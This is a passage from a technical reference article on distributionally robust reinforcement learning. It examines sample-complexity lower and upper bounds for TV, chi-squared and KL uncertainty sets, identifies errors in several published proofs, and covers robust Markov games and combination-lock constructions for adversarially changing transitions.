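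The difficulty in this example depends on the TV ball being unrestricted. Earlier papers require absolute continuity, meaning that distributions in the ball can only put probability on outcomes that are possible under the nominal distribution. This requirement would remove the difficulty. The restricted ball around the good state's transition contains only that transition, so every policy has a robust value of 3 and there is nothing to learn. The same is true of chi-squared and KL balls, so the example gives no lower bound for them.

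But under the restricted definition, a tiny change in the simulator can change the robust value sharply. If the simulated car skids once in a billion steps, the restricted and unrestricted balls coincide, and the best robust value is about 2.79. If the skid probability is exactly zero, the restricted value jumps to 3, although no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two simulators. The unrestricted value barely changes. Requiring absolute continuity therefore rules out the exact example but not similar ones, and Lu and colleagues note that exponentially many episodes are still necessary if the good state leads to the bad one with a probability such as 2^(−H).

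Lu and colleagues also report that the regret bound in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) is invalid because its proof misuses one of the paper's own lemmas. The paper claimed regret of order √K for TV sets when the nominal transitions can reach every state.

The smooth behaviour of the unrestricted ball also lets Lu and colleagues extend the older theory to it. They mix the nominal distribution with a small share ε of the uniform distribution. Every state then has positive probability, so absolute continuity holds and the known formula for the worst-case average applies. As ε goes to zero, the formula changes by at most 2Hε, and the worst-case average converges to its value for the original distribution. The formula therefore holds without the restriction.

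This formula has ρ/2 in the 2024 workshop version by Lu and colleagues and ρ in the 2026 revision. With ρ/2, the best robust value in the example would be 2.895, which contradicts the step-by-step values in the workshop version's proof.

The extension matters for the separation because queries and trajectories can be compared fairly only if both learners face the same ball. Lu and colleagues state that the earlier generative-model results carry over directly. They count the paper by Shi and colleagues among those that assume absolute continuity, although the adversary in its lower bound already moves the agent out of a state it never leaves in the nominal model. Shi and colleagues put the unknown probabilities at the start state, where a learner collects data in every episode, while Lu and colleagues put them in a state that no episode reaches.

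### Scores, benchmarks and links between states

The linear regret also depends on how one scores a policy. All policies earn the same nominal reward, so regret measured by nominal reward is zero. The loss in a particular deployment may be much smaller than the robust regret. If the real road causes a skid at the first step with probability 0.01 and otherwise behaves like the simulator, the wrong steering lowers expected reward by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per episode, a tenth of the worst-case figure.

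The linear regret also depends on the benchmark, which is a policy that is optimal for the true version. Choosing that policy takes knowledge that the training data cannot provide. An alternative goal is the best value that a policy can guarantee in both versions, which treats the learner's ignorance as part of the uncertainty. That value is 2.77, and the coin toss achieves it without any data. The theorem is therefore no obstacle for a designer who can accept this more cautious goal, although the learner never finds out how to handle a skid.

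The proof also assumes that the transition probabilities at one state carry no information about those at another. This is standard in the tabular model, which treats the probabilities at each state as separate unknowns. But in a real car, the same tyres and road surface affect both normal driving and skids. If a known physical model connects the two, data from normal driving may help identify the better way to steer out of a skid, and the two versions would no longer produce identical data.

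In the abstract of their 2024 conference paper, Lu and colleagues say sample-efficient learning is unattainable "without additional assumptions". The claim concerns guarantees that must hold for every problem with a TV set. Many individual problems can still be learned efficiently, for instance if the agent often visits every state in the nominal environment, or if the lowest optimal robust value over all states is zero, an assumption called vanishing minimal value.

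### Simulators that permit resets

The theorem applies to a simulator if every run must begin at the start state, because data collection is then interactive in the theorem's sense. It gives no lower bound if the learner can place the car in a skid at step 2 and observe the next state. Each such reset is equivalent to one query to a generative model, and about 20 of them are enough to answer the question.

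Lu and colleagues remark in the workshop version that practitioners commonly train robust policies in simulators through interaction. The software does not require this. The simulator's program contains the transition probabilities at the bad state even if no ordinary run ever uses them, and a programmer can often set the state directly. On a physical test track, doing the same may not be safe, so the theorem's restriction is more realistic there.

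In the example, resets don't help if they can only reload states saved during a run. Many programs offer this kind of reset, which saves time when an interesting state is far from the start. But here a run can save only the good state, so the learner still never sees a skid, and the same lower bound holds.

Deliberate disturbances during training help. Suppose the simulator pushes the car into a skid with probability 0.1 at the first step and then continues as normal. In 200 episodes the learner sees about 20 skids, and if it tries action 0 in each, it gets roughly the same information as from 20 queries. The designer must know which disturbance to apply, though. The choice is obvious with two states, but in a large problem the designer may not know in advance which states determine the worst case.

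## Lower bounds for chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler robust sets

The two-state example depends on a TV adversary that can reach states that never appear in training. Chi-squared and KL adversaries cannot reach such states, so with enough episodes the learner sees every state that matters in the worst case. Interactive data collection would still be a problem if this took too many episodes.

He and colleagues state that for all three balls some problems have regret of at least order 2^A·√K, because a state that decides the worst case is exponentially rare in training. But Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, write that chi-squared and KL sets are "not affected by rarely visited states", and for chi-squared sets they give an upper bound that is polynomial in every parameter. Their revised version, *ORVIT*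 (2026), published in the AAAI proceedings, omits that remark but keeps the bounds, which still require no assumption about how often the agent visits each state.

### The claimed bounds

The introductions of both versions give the following sample counts, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. A sample is a single step, so dividing by H gives the number of episodes.

| Robust set | Claimed lower bound | Claimed upper bound |
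|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² | H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε² |
| KL | H⁵SA/(p_min·ε²) | H⁵·e^(2H²)·SA/(p_min·ε²) |

As before, p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. The theorems for KL sets also divide by ρ².

For chi-squared sets, the two bounds agree. Ghosh and colleagues note that they also have the same form as the rate for a learner that can query every state, after adding a factor of H for transitions that change from step to step. If the bounds were correct, restricting the learner to trajectories would barely increase the number of samples it needs.

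Their algorithm, ORVIT, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the robust value. Before each episode, it computes the observed transition frequencies and solves the robust Bellman equation backwards, using the ball around those frequencies. It adds a bonus to the upper estimate and subtracts it from the lower one. The bonus shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to the state-action pair at that step, and it should be large enough to keep the true robust value between the two estimates. The learner then takes the action with the highest upper estimate, which favours actions it has rarely tried. After K episodes, it returns one of its K policies at random.

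### A chain of coin flips

The following check of the chi-squared upper bound is this reference's own calculation. An agent starts in a chain state. At each of L steps, it continues along the chain or exits with probability ½ each, whatever it does. Exiting gives a total reward of 1. If the agent is still in the chain after L steps, it chooses between two actions with mean rewards ½ and ½ + ε, and the episode ends. The learner doesn't know which action is better.

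Because transitions may depend on the step, three states are enough: one for the chain, an exit state with reward 1, and a final state with reward 0. The episode has H = L + 1 steps.

A chi-squared ball of radius ρ = 1 around a fair coin contains a coin that always lands on "continue", because the distance between them is (½)²/½ + (½)²/½ = 1. The adversary chooses this coin at every step, since exiting is worth 1 and continuing is worth at most ½ + ε. The agent therefore reaches the last choice with probability 1 in the worst case and with probability 2^(−L) in training. Taking the worse action there lowers the robust value by ε but the nominal value by only ε/2^L.

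The two-point argument gives a lower bound on the number of episodes. Only visits to the last choice help tell the two versions apart, and each contributes a KL divergence of at most 4ε² for small ε. After K episodes the total divergence is at most 4ε²K/2^L. For K = 2^L/(8ε²), the two error probabilities therefore add up to at least ½ by Pinsker's inequality. A learner that favours the better action with probability above ¾ in both versions needs more than 2^L/(8ε²) episodes.

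For ε = 0.1 and a target accuracy just under 0.05, which requires favouring the better action, the comparison is:

| L | Episodes needed in the chain | Claimed to be enough, H⁴(1 + ρ)SA/0.05² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁸ |
| 40 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 5.0 × 10¹¹ |

At L = 40 the chain needs about a thousand times the claimed number of episodes. The constants and logarithms omitted from the last column could explain a factor of that size, but not the factor of 10¹⁹ at L = 100, and the ratio keeps growing with L. The polynomial upper bound for chi-squared sets therefore does not hold for all episode lengths. Letting the hidden constant depend on H could make the bound true as worded, but then the factor H⁵ would have no meaning.

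No exploration strategy can help here, because the learner's actions have no effect until the last choice. A learner that could query that state directly would need only on the order of 1/ε² queries.

The noisy final reward is used for convenience, but ORVIT treats the reward function as known, so a strict counterexample should put all the uncertainty into the transitions. Suppose the two final actions lead to a state of reward 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and otherwise to a state of reward 0. The adversary lowers these probabilities to 0 and 0.11. Choosing the wrong action then loses 0.11, and the learner still has to tell 0.5 from 0.6 at a state it reaches once in 2^L episodes.

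The chain also answers a possible objection to the exponential result of He and colleagues, that it requires a large radius. Their lemma concerns problems in which a state is 2^(2A) times as likely in the worst case as in training. In the chain, a chi-squared adversary spreads this shift over many steps, and the radius stays at 1. A single-step shift of the same size would require a radius of order 2^(2A). The factor 1 + ρ in the bound of Ghosh and colleagues would then be just as large, and the two results would be compatible.

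### The gap in the upper-bound proof

The regret in each episode is at most the difference between the upper and lower estimates at the start state. To show that this difference shrinks as data accumulate, the proof works backward through the episode, relating the difference at each step to the difference at the next.

At a given state and action, the difference is at most a few bonuses plus

(worst-case average of the next upper estimate) − (worst-case average of the next lower estimate).

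This expression is at most the average of the next difference under the transitions that are worst for the lower estimate. In the chain, these transitions always continue, so uncertainty about the last choice reaches the start state undiminished, whereas under the nominal transitions it would halve at every step. Since the data come from the nominal transitions, a correct proof must account for the mismatch between them and the worst-case transitions. He and colleagues do so with the supremal visitation ratio C_vr, the largest ratio of worst-case to nominal visiting probability, which equals 2^L in the chain.

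In the 2025 preprint, Ghosh and colleagues instead drop the lower estimate and replace the worst-case average of the upper estimate with its nominal average. They then treat the difference between this nominal average and the next observed gap as noise, and use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to argue that the noise nearly cancels over many episodes. But the expected value of this noise is the nominal average of the dropped lower estimate rather than zero. In the chain, this is at least about ½ at the first step of every episode once the learner knows the reward for exiting, so the sum grows like K/2 rather than √K. The preprint describes these terms as having nonnegative expected values, but Azuma–Hoeffding limits the growth of a sum only if the expected values are never positive.

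A second slip affects the powers of H and S. The bonus for chi-squared sets contains a term of order √ρ·H²S/√N. The proof sums this term over all visits as if it shrank like 1/N, but it shrinks like 1/√N. The correct sum is of order √(ρH⁶S³AK), larger than the claimed regret of √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK), so the proof would not give the stated rate even for problems without rare states. The AAAI version of *ORVIT* has the same term in its bonus.

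Growth of order √K on a fixed problem is not in doubt. He et al. prove it for chi-squared sets, with a coefficient that contains √C_vr. The coin chain is consistent with their bound. The AAAI publication page for *ORVIT*, dated 14 March 2026, has no correction notice.

### KL sets and the factor e^(2H²)

The same chain works for KL sets. If the agent continues with nominal probability e^(−ρ) at each step, a KL adversary of radius ρ can make it continue every time. The agent then reaches the last choice with nominal probability e^(−ρL), and learning takes on the order of e^(ρL)/ε² episodes. Continuing on a fair coin flip corresponds to ρ = ln 2, about 0.69.

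This doesn't contradict the KL upper bound at moderate radii, because the factor e^(2H²) in that bound is very large, about 10¹⁴⁶⁰ for H = 41. He and colleagues also prove an upper bound for KL sets. With a fair coin and L = 40, it is about 5 × 10²⁰/ε² episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Their bound is far smaller even though it depends on C_vr.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the exponential factor as part of the fundamental difficulty of KL sets, not an artefact of the proof. The chain partly supports this, since it shows that some exponential dependence on the episode length is unavoidable under interaction at a fixed radius, whereas Wang and colleagues' upper bounds for learners with a generative model have none. But the chain accounts only for e^(ρL), and neither paper shows that an exponent of order H² is necessary.

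The preprint also makes an assumption that it ignores when it claims generality. The formula for the worst case over a KL ball maximises over a variable ν, and Ghosh and colleagues assume that the best ν stays above a positive constant. When the adversary can force the worst outcome, the best ν is zero, so the assumption excludes the chain at exactly the radius where the adversary can make the agent continue with certainty. Without the assumption, the upper bound fails for very large radii. For example, if ρ = 100 and the agent continues with nominal probability e^(−100), a chain with L = 40 needs about e^4000 episodes, while the claimed bound is roughly e^3480.

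### Hard instances without a rare state

The AAAI version states the lower bounds without proof, and the preprint only sketches the argument. The sketch uses a family of S problems, each with just three states. From the start state, every action leads to the second state with probability p and to the third with probability 1 − p, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches until the episode ends. The third state gives a reward of 1, and the second gives a noisy reward whose mean depends on the action.

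In the first problem, one action in the second state has mean μ. In each of the others, a different action has the higher mean √S·μ and is the best choice. The adversary raises the probability of reaching the second state from p to some larger p̃, because that state is worth less. With μ of order √(A/(SKp)), Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the regret on some problem in the family is at least of order

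(p̃/√p)·√(H⁴SAK).

The construction for chi-squared sets uses p = ½, so the learner visits the decisive state in half of all episodes. The construction for KL sets uses p = 1 − p_min, which is also at least ½. Neither can therefore be used to measure how much harder learning becomes when the decisive state is rare, so the resulting bounds are polynomial.

The family cannot give even the polynomial bound, because its regret is too small. If no mean reward is negative, the worst policy loses at most √S·μ per step in the second state, and the agent spends H − 1 steps there with probability p̃. The regret over K episodes is therefore at most p̃(H − 1)√S·μ·K. For the chosen μ, this is of order (p̃/√p)·H·√(AK). The claimed lower bound exceeds this maximum by a factor of about H√S, which is 300 for H = 100 and S = 9. The sketch contains a factor of S·H that its description of the problems doesn't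 explain.

The dependence on ρ also needs fixing. With p = ½, the adversary raises the probability to (1 + √ρ)/2, which exceeds 1 when ρ > 1. For ρ ≤ 1, 1 + ρ lies between 1 and 2, so the argument shows no real growth with the radius. This is easy to fix by taking p = 1/(1 + ρ). The adversary can then make the second state certain, and p̃/√p equals √(1 + ρ) for every radius.

For KL sets, the lower bound in the introduction has p_min in the denominator, but the one in the theorem has (1 − p_min)ρ². Since p_min is at most ½ whenever any transition is random, the theorem's factor 1/(1 − p_min) is at most 2, so it does not make the bound grow as transitions become rarer. Taking p = p_min instead would give a bound that grows as ρ²/p_min, up to logarithms, as long as the adversary cannot yet force the second state. The radius would then be in the numerator, as in the lower bound of Wang and colleagues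 for generative models.

### Small radii

The lower-bound theorem requires K to be at least A but gives no range for ρ. At ρ = 0, the chi-squared lower bound of H⁵SA/ε² steps would contradict the upper bound of SAH⁴/ε² steps for ordinary reinforcement learning. In its review of earlier work, the preprint cites an ordinary regret of √(H³SAK), which is a factor of √H below its own lower bound at ρ = 0. The problem is easier to see in the KL lower bound on regret, which divides by ρ² and so grows without limit as ρ approaches zero and the adversary loses all power.

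The conflict extends to small positive radii. A chi-squared adversary lowers the average value of the next state by at most √ρ·H/2 per step, and so lowers the value of a policy by at most √ρ·H²/2. If ρ is at most ε²/H⁴, a learner can ignore the adversary and find a policy within ε/2 of optimal for the ordinary problem, and that policy's robust value will be within ε of the best.

At a fixed positive radius and for long episodes, by contrast, the claimed chi-squared lower bound is true but weak. If the coin chain has A actions at the end and the agent continues with probability 1/(1 + ρ), the bandit argument gives a lower bound of order A(1 + ρ)^L/ε² episodes, which exceeds H⁴(1 + ρ)SA/ε² once L is large enough. In between, the generative-model rates suggest a lower bound of H⁴(1 + ρH)SA/ε² steps, which neither version of the paper proves. This bound is natural because it equals the ordinary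 rate at ρ = 0 and has order H⁵ at ρ = 1.

### How the cost of rare states depends on the radius

With the continuation probability set so that the adversary can just force the agent along the chain, the last choice is rarer in training by these factors:

| Radius ρ | Chi-squared, L = 40 | Chi-squared, L = 100 | KL, L = 40 | KL, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 14,000 | 55 | 22,000 |
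| 1 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

For chi-squared sets, no arrangement of a single rare state can be worse than the chain. Suppose a policy reaches some state after L transitions with probability d in training and w in the worst case. A mistake there that lowers the robust value by ε must cost ε/w each time the agent makes it, and detecting a difference of that size takes on the order of w²/(dε²) episodes. The ratio P/P* has a mean square of at most 1 + ρ at each step, because that is what the chi-squared ball allows. Multiplying these ratios along a trajectory and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

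w² ≤ d·(1 + ρ)^L.

The rare state therefore requires at most on the order of (1 + ρ)^L/ε² episodes, and the chain attains this bound. For ρ up to about 1/H, the factor (1 + ρ)^L is below 3, so rare states add little to the number of episodes needed. The remark by Ghosh and colleagues is close to correct in this range, although a full guarantee would also have to handle many states and uncertain transitions at once.

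Ghosh and colleagues use small radii in their simulations, which compare ORVIT with He and colleagues' algorithm and the non-robust UCBVI. The two standard test problems are a gambling game and a walk across a slippery frozen lake, with episodes of 40 and 80 steps. They report lower robust regret for ORVIT over 2,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs. The chi-squared radius is 0.05, so (1 + ρ)^L is at most about 50. Good performance at this radius is compatible with an exponential lower bound at ρ = 1.

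KL sets offer no such protection at small radii, because a KL adversary can magnify a single rare transition much more. With ρ = 0.1, a KL adversary can raise a probability of 10⁻¹² to about 0.0047, which makes w²/d about 2 × 10⁷ after one step. A chi-squared adversary with the same radius can raise it only to 3 × 10⁻⁷, which makes w²/d about 0.1.

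## Robust games with several learners

A robust Markov game extends the robust Markov decision process to several agents. At each step every agent picks an action, and the joint action determines each agent's reward and the next state. Agent i has its own robust set with radius ρ_i. Its robust value V_i(π) is its expected total reward when all agents follow the joint policy π and the transitions are the worst in that set for agent i. The worst transitions for one agent may be good for another, so there may be no single environment that produces all the robust values.

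Usually no joint policy is best for everyone. Papers therefore look for an equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own part. The distance from equilibrium is

Gap(π) = max_i [ max_{π'_i} V_i(π'_i, π_−i) − V_i(π) ],

where π_−i stands for the policies of the other agents. The regret is the sum of the gaps over K episodes. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium they may share a random signal, which makes it much easier to compute.

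Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, use a small game in their experiments that shows what the gap measures. Two agents each choose a risky or a safe action and then move to a state that pays both of them 1, 0.6 or 0. If both take the risk, they get 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. If both play safe, they get 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0.6. If they choose differently, the three payoffs have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With the KL radius of 0.25 from the experiment, the values are:

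| Joint action | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Both risky | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Both safe | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Different choices | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Playing safe together is a robust equilibrium, but so is taking the risk together, because an agent that switches alone drops to 0.35. The gap counts only what one agent can gain by switching alone, so two agents that always take the risk have zero regret, even though both would do better in the worst case if they both played safe.

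### Linear regret in games

For TV uncertainty sets, Farhat and colleagues claim that regret is at least of order ρK · min{H, ∏A_i}, where A_i is the number of actions of agent i and ∏A_i is the number of joint actions. As in the two-state example, training never leaves the good state, but at the first step the adversary can move the agents to a bad state with probability ρ (support shift). In the bad state, only one secret joint action earns a reward and leads back to the good state, and the training data contain no information about which one it is.

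The proof wrongly assumes that an agent which knows its own part of the secret wastes far fewer steps than the learner. Such an agent cannot escape the bad state while the others play the wrong actions. Suppose five agents, each with four actions, draw a joint action at random before every episode and stick to it in the bad state. One agent can gain by switching alone only if exactly one of the five actions is wrong, which has probability 15/1,024. For H = 21 and ρ = 0.1, the average gap is about 0.03 per episode, while the claimed order is about 2. With ten agents the average gap falls to about 0.00006, so a constant factor cannot repair the claim. The regret on this game still grows linearly in K, but with a much smaller coefficient than claimed.

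The claimed rate is correct for a team whose regret is measured against the best joint policy. Even then, it never exceeds ρHK, the single-agent rate.

Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, give an example that works for the equilibrium gap. Two agents again face a bad state that only the adversary can reach, and afterwards exactly one of them wins a reward. If they choose different actions in the bad state, each wins with probability ½. If they choose the same action, one wins with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The game's two versions differ in which agent is favored when both choose a given action. In each version, each agent has one action that raises its chance of winning by δ = p − ½ whatever the other does, and in the other version the opposite action has this advantage.

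The data are identical in both versions, so an agent picks action 1 in the bad state with the same probability x in both. It loses ρδ(1 − x) per episode in one version and ρδx in the other. Each agent could correct its own mistake alone, so the gap includes the full loss. The losses of both agents across both versions add up to 2ρδ per episode, so in at least one version, some agent's regret is at least ρδK/2. For p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 per episode, the same as in the single-agent example. Joining H copies of the game gives the theorem's rate of ρHK.

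### A bound that grows with the number of joint actions

Farhat and colleagues' second lower bound is for KL sets, where support shift cannot occur. They claim that in some robust game, regret is at least of order √(K · ∏A_i).

The game has one state and one step. Every joint action pays all agents 1 with probability ½, except for one secret joint action, which pays with probability ½ + ε. Each joint action is thus an arm of an ordinary bandit, and the √(NK) bound for N arms applies with N = ∏A_i. (The adversary here changes the rewards rather than the transitions, but one can fix this by adding a second step in which the state determines the reward.)

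Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so the rate is 32√K. With the constant from the bandit proof, the regret after 10,000 episodes is at least 141, and getting the average loss below 0.01 takes at least 20,000 episodes. Ten such agents have over a million joint actions and would need about 20 million episodes. If the bound depended only on the largest individual action set, it would be 78 episodes for any number of agents.

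However, the bandit proof measures the loss relative to the secret joint action, while the theorem is about the equilibrium gap. A joint action that differs from the secret one in at least two agents' choices is an exact Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone still wins with probability ½. If five agents draw a joint action at random in every episode, their average gap is 15ε/1,024, about 1/68 of their loss relative to the secret action. With ten agents, the ratio is about 1/35,000. The game therefore proves the bound for a team maximizing its common reward, but not for agents seeking an equilibrium.

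The bound does not require robustness either, since with ρ = 0 the game is the same bandit and the bound is unchanged. The proof includes the claim that robust regret is at least as large as ordinary regret, but a KL adversary narrows the differences in value between joint actions. A small advantage ε shrinks to about 0.93ε at ρ = 0.1 and 0.61ε at ρ = 0.5. Slightly above ρ = ln 2 (about 0.69), the adversary can reduce every reward to zero, and the regret disappears.

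### Whether agents can avoid the dependence

Farhat and colleagues conclude that a dependence on the joint action space "may be inevitable" in robust games. They argue that robust agents must estimate the whole nominal model to find the worst case, whereas agents in an ordinary game can estimate their performance directly from samples. They acknowledge that ordinary games avoid this dependence. In V-learning, for example, each agent runs a bandit-style rule over its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Such methods find correlated equilibria with a number of samples that depends on the size of the largest individual action set rather than on the product of all the agents' action set sizes. Since the lower-bound game is just as hard at ρ = 0, it cannot explain why robust games should differ from ordinary ones.

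The argument about estimation does raise a real difficulty, because an agent that doesn't track joint actions cannot distinguish some games with different robust values. Suppose another agent flips a fair coin to choose between two actions. In one game, the first action always leads to a state of value 1 and the second always leads to a state of value 0. In another game, both actions lead to either state with probability ½. An agent that records only its own actions and outcomes sees each state half the time in both games. But a TV adversary with ρ = 0.1 responds to each joint action separately, so the robust value is 0.45 in the first game and 0.40 in the second.

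In games with a single decision, the agents can overcome this by repetition. They draw a joint action and play it in about 1/ε² successive episodes, and each agent computes its worst-case value from the outcomes, with an error of order ε for TV sets. These values serve as nearly exact payoffs in an ordinary game, where bandit rules reach a coarse correlated equilibrium after about A_max/ε² draws, with A_max the largest number of actions of any agent. The total is of order A_max/ε⁴ episodes up to logarithmic factors, so defining robust sets for each joint action does not by itself make the number of episodes grow with the number of joint actions. In longer games, the agents would have to return to the same state before they could repeat a joint action, and whether they can still avoid this growth is open.

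Other papers avoid the product by changing the robust set. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary change the average transition that an agent experiences after its own action, instead of the transition for each joint action. Both games in the coin example then have a robust value of 0.40, and the agent's own records are enough. This method also assumes a generative model, so the result does not cover agents limited to trajectories.

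In the comparison by Farhat and colleagues, the bound of Shi, Gai and colleagues is of order H⁶S · ΣA_i · min{1/ρ, H}/ε⁴ samples, while the bound for the standard TV set is of order H³S · ∏A_i · min{1/ρ, H}/ε². For H = 10, ε = 1 and four actions per agent, the first bound is about 20 times larger than the second with five agents and is smaller only with eight or more. The known lower bound for the standard set under a generative model has A_max in place of the product, so with five agents and four actions each, the upper and lower bounds for that set differ by a factor of 256.

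Contamination sets also avoid the product under a generative model. With probability ρ, the adversary replaces the nominal transition with an arbitrary one. The worst-case average is (1 − ρ) times the nominal average plus ρ times the lowest value, so an agent can again use averages over the other agents' actions.

### What the algorithms achieve

For interactive learning with TV sets, Farhat and colleagues assume failure states, which give no reward and which the agents can never leave. This removes the linear lower bound, because the lowest value is then known to be zero. They state a regret bound of order √(min{1/ρ, H} · H²SK · ∏A_i), where ρ is the smallest of the agents' radii. The proof contains the same error as the ORVIT proof in summing the exploration bonus. With the bonus as written, the sum is of order √(H⁶S³K · ∏A_i).

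Their KL bound contains the factor e^(2H²), which they say can be replaced by 1/p_min. The coin chain is a counterexample, since it counts as a game with a single agent. Its transition probabilities are never tiny, so the replacement would make the bound polynomial, but the chain requires about 2^L episodes.

Zheng and Lin handle large state spaces with a linear model, in which every transition distribution is a weighted average of d unknown distributions with known weights. The adversary may change each of the d distributions by up to ρ in TV distance. Assuming vanishing minimal value, they bound the regret by order dH · min{H, 1/ρ} · √K, where ρ is again the smallest radius. The number of joint actions does not appear in the bound, but d can depend on it. Without further structure, a game with ten states and 1,024 joint actions requires d = 10,240.

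The bound also requires conditions on the weights and on the nominal transitions. Zheng and Lin show that their analysis needs more than vanishing minimal value by giving a three-state problem in which the sum of their exploration bonuses grows linearly in K. They present the conditions on the weights as applicable to finite games too, but the theorem does not cover those games. It requires the next state to have a probability density, which is impossible when the set of states is finite.

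Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace tables and linear models with general classes of functions, such as neural networks. The main terms in their upper bound on regret are of order d√K and H · B² · √(K · log(|F||G|)). Here F contains the candidate value functions, G contains functions that help compute the worst case, and B bounds the size of the loss used in that computation. The coefficient d measures how well small errors on past data guarantee accurate values for new joint policies. The introduction lists this upper bound among the paper's contributions, but no lower bound.

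Neither S nor ∏A_i appears explicitly, and Ghosh and colleagues present this as breaking the dependence on joint actions. But log|F| can reintroduce that dependence. A class that can represent every table of values for ten states and 1,024 joint actions has 10,240 free entries per step, and log|F| grows in proportion to that number. The coefficients can also hide the difficulty of learning about rare states. For the coin chain with a chi-squared radius of 1, F can be small, so d or B² must grow roughly like 2^(L/2) for the bound to hold.

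The algorithm is also impractical as stated, because in every episode it evaluates each deterministic joint policy separately. Five agents with four actions each, ten states and ten steps have about 10³⁰¹ such policies.

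## Transitions that an adversary changes between episodes

The lower bounds so far, including those for games, concern a nominal environment that stays the same throughout training. In the second protocol, an adversary may choose different transitions for every episode, and hindsight regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy:

Regret(K) = max_π Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V_k(π) − V_k(π_k) ],

where V_k(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the transitions of episode k.

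Low hindsight regret is possible if the adversary changes only the rewards. For fixed but unknown transitions, *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) gives an algorithm with regret of order H·X·√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where X is the total number of states over all steps.

Changing transitions are much harder. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that for every algorithm there is a sequence of problems, with only two actions and at most two states per step, on which hindsight regret is at least of order min{√(2^H·K), K}. The average regret per episode therefore cannot start to fall until K is of order 2^H.

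### A lock that gives no partial credit

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. After the first step, the agent is always in one of two states, labelled 0 and 1, of which one is live and the other is dead. A hidden code with one binary digit per step determines the right action in the live state. The right action has the same label as the state if the digit is 0, and the opposite label if it is 1.

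From a live state, the right action leads to the next live state and the wrong one to the next dead state. From a dead state, both actions lead to the next dead state. The only reward comes at the end, when the agent receives 1 with probability ½ + ε in the live state and ½ − ε in the dead state.

The code is the same in every episode, but before each one the adversary tosses a fair coin for every step to decide whether label 0 or label 1 is live there. If the live labels stayed the same, the lock would be easy to open, because each step would have only four state-action pairs, each with a deterministic outcome. The learner could map them one by one and then compare the two final states.

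With changing labels, the learner cannot tell whether it has made a mistake. Suppose the code is 1, 0, 1 and the learner sees the same labels in two episodes:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels seen in both episodes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions in the first episode | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Live labels in the first episode | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions in the second episode | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
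| Live labels in the second episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first episode, every action is right and the agent ends in the live state. In the second, the first action is wrong and the agent is in the dead state from step 2 on. Both sequences of live labels are equally likely, so the labels the learner sees carry no information about whether its actions were right. Only the final reward carries that information, and it depends on the whole code at once.

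This difficulty arises because a transition observed in one episode doesn't help to predict the same transition in the next. The learner has plenty of data from both states, since at any given step the agent is in each of them in half of all episodes, whatever its policy. In the two-state example and the coin chain, by contrast, the learner lacked data from the states that mattered.

The best policy does not change either, because following the code is optimal in every episode, whichever labels are live. The adversary also doesn't need to react to the learner.

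Tian and colleagues derive the bound by using an algorithm for the lock to play a bandit with one arm per code. In each round, the player generates random labels and feeds them to the algorithm step by step. Comparing the algorithm's actions with these labels gives a guess at the code. The player pulls the corresponding arm and returns the payoff to the algorithm as the final reward. The algorithm's input is indistinguishable from that of the lock, so its regret is the same in both problems, and the bandit bound of order √(NK) for N arms applies.

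The agent starts in the dead state in half of all episodes, so the average return is ½ with the right code and ½ − ε with any other. Tian and colleagues count 2^H codes for an episode of H + 1 steps, but the last digit does not affect the transitions they define. There are therefore 2^(H−1) different codes, which changes only the constant in the lower bound.

### Twenty steps

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives a simpler version of the lock. The agent always starts in the live state, the code is a sequence of actions, and the last action counts too. With two actions, an episode of H steps has 2^H possible codes, which is 1,048,576 for H = 20.

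Suppose first that the right sequence always gives reward 1 and every other sequence gives 0. Until the learner finds the right sequence, it sees only random labels and zero rewards, so it can do no better than try one sequence after another. If the adversary draws the right sequence at random, the learner finds it by episode k with probability at most k/2^20. The best fixed policy gets reward 1 in every episode.

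Once the learner finds the sequence, this version causes no further regret. To show that regret can keep growing, the proof uses noisy rewards, with an advantage ε for the right sequence that shrinks as K grows. With the constant from the bandit proof earlier, the regret is then at least √(2^20·K)/(16√2) for K of at least 2^20. The larger of the two bounds is:

| Episodes K | Rewards | Regret at least | Per episode |
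|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | certain | 9,950 | 0.995 |
| 1 million | certain | 523,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 million | certain | 524,000 | 0.005 |
| 10 billion | noisy | 4.5 million | 0.0005 |

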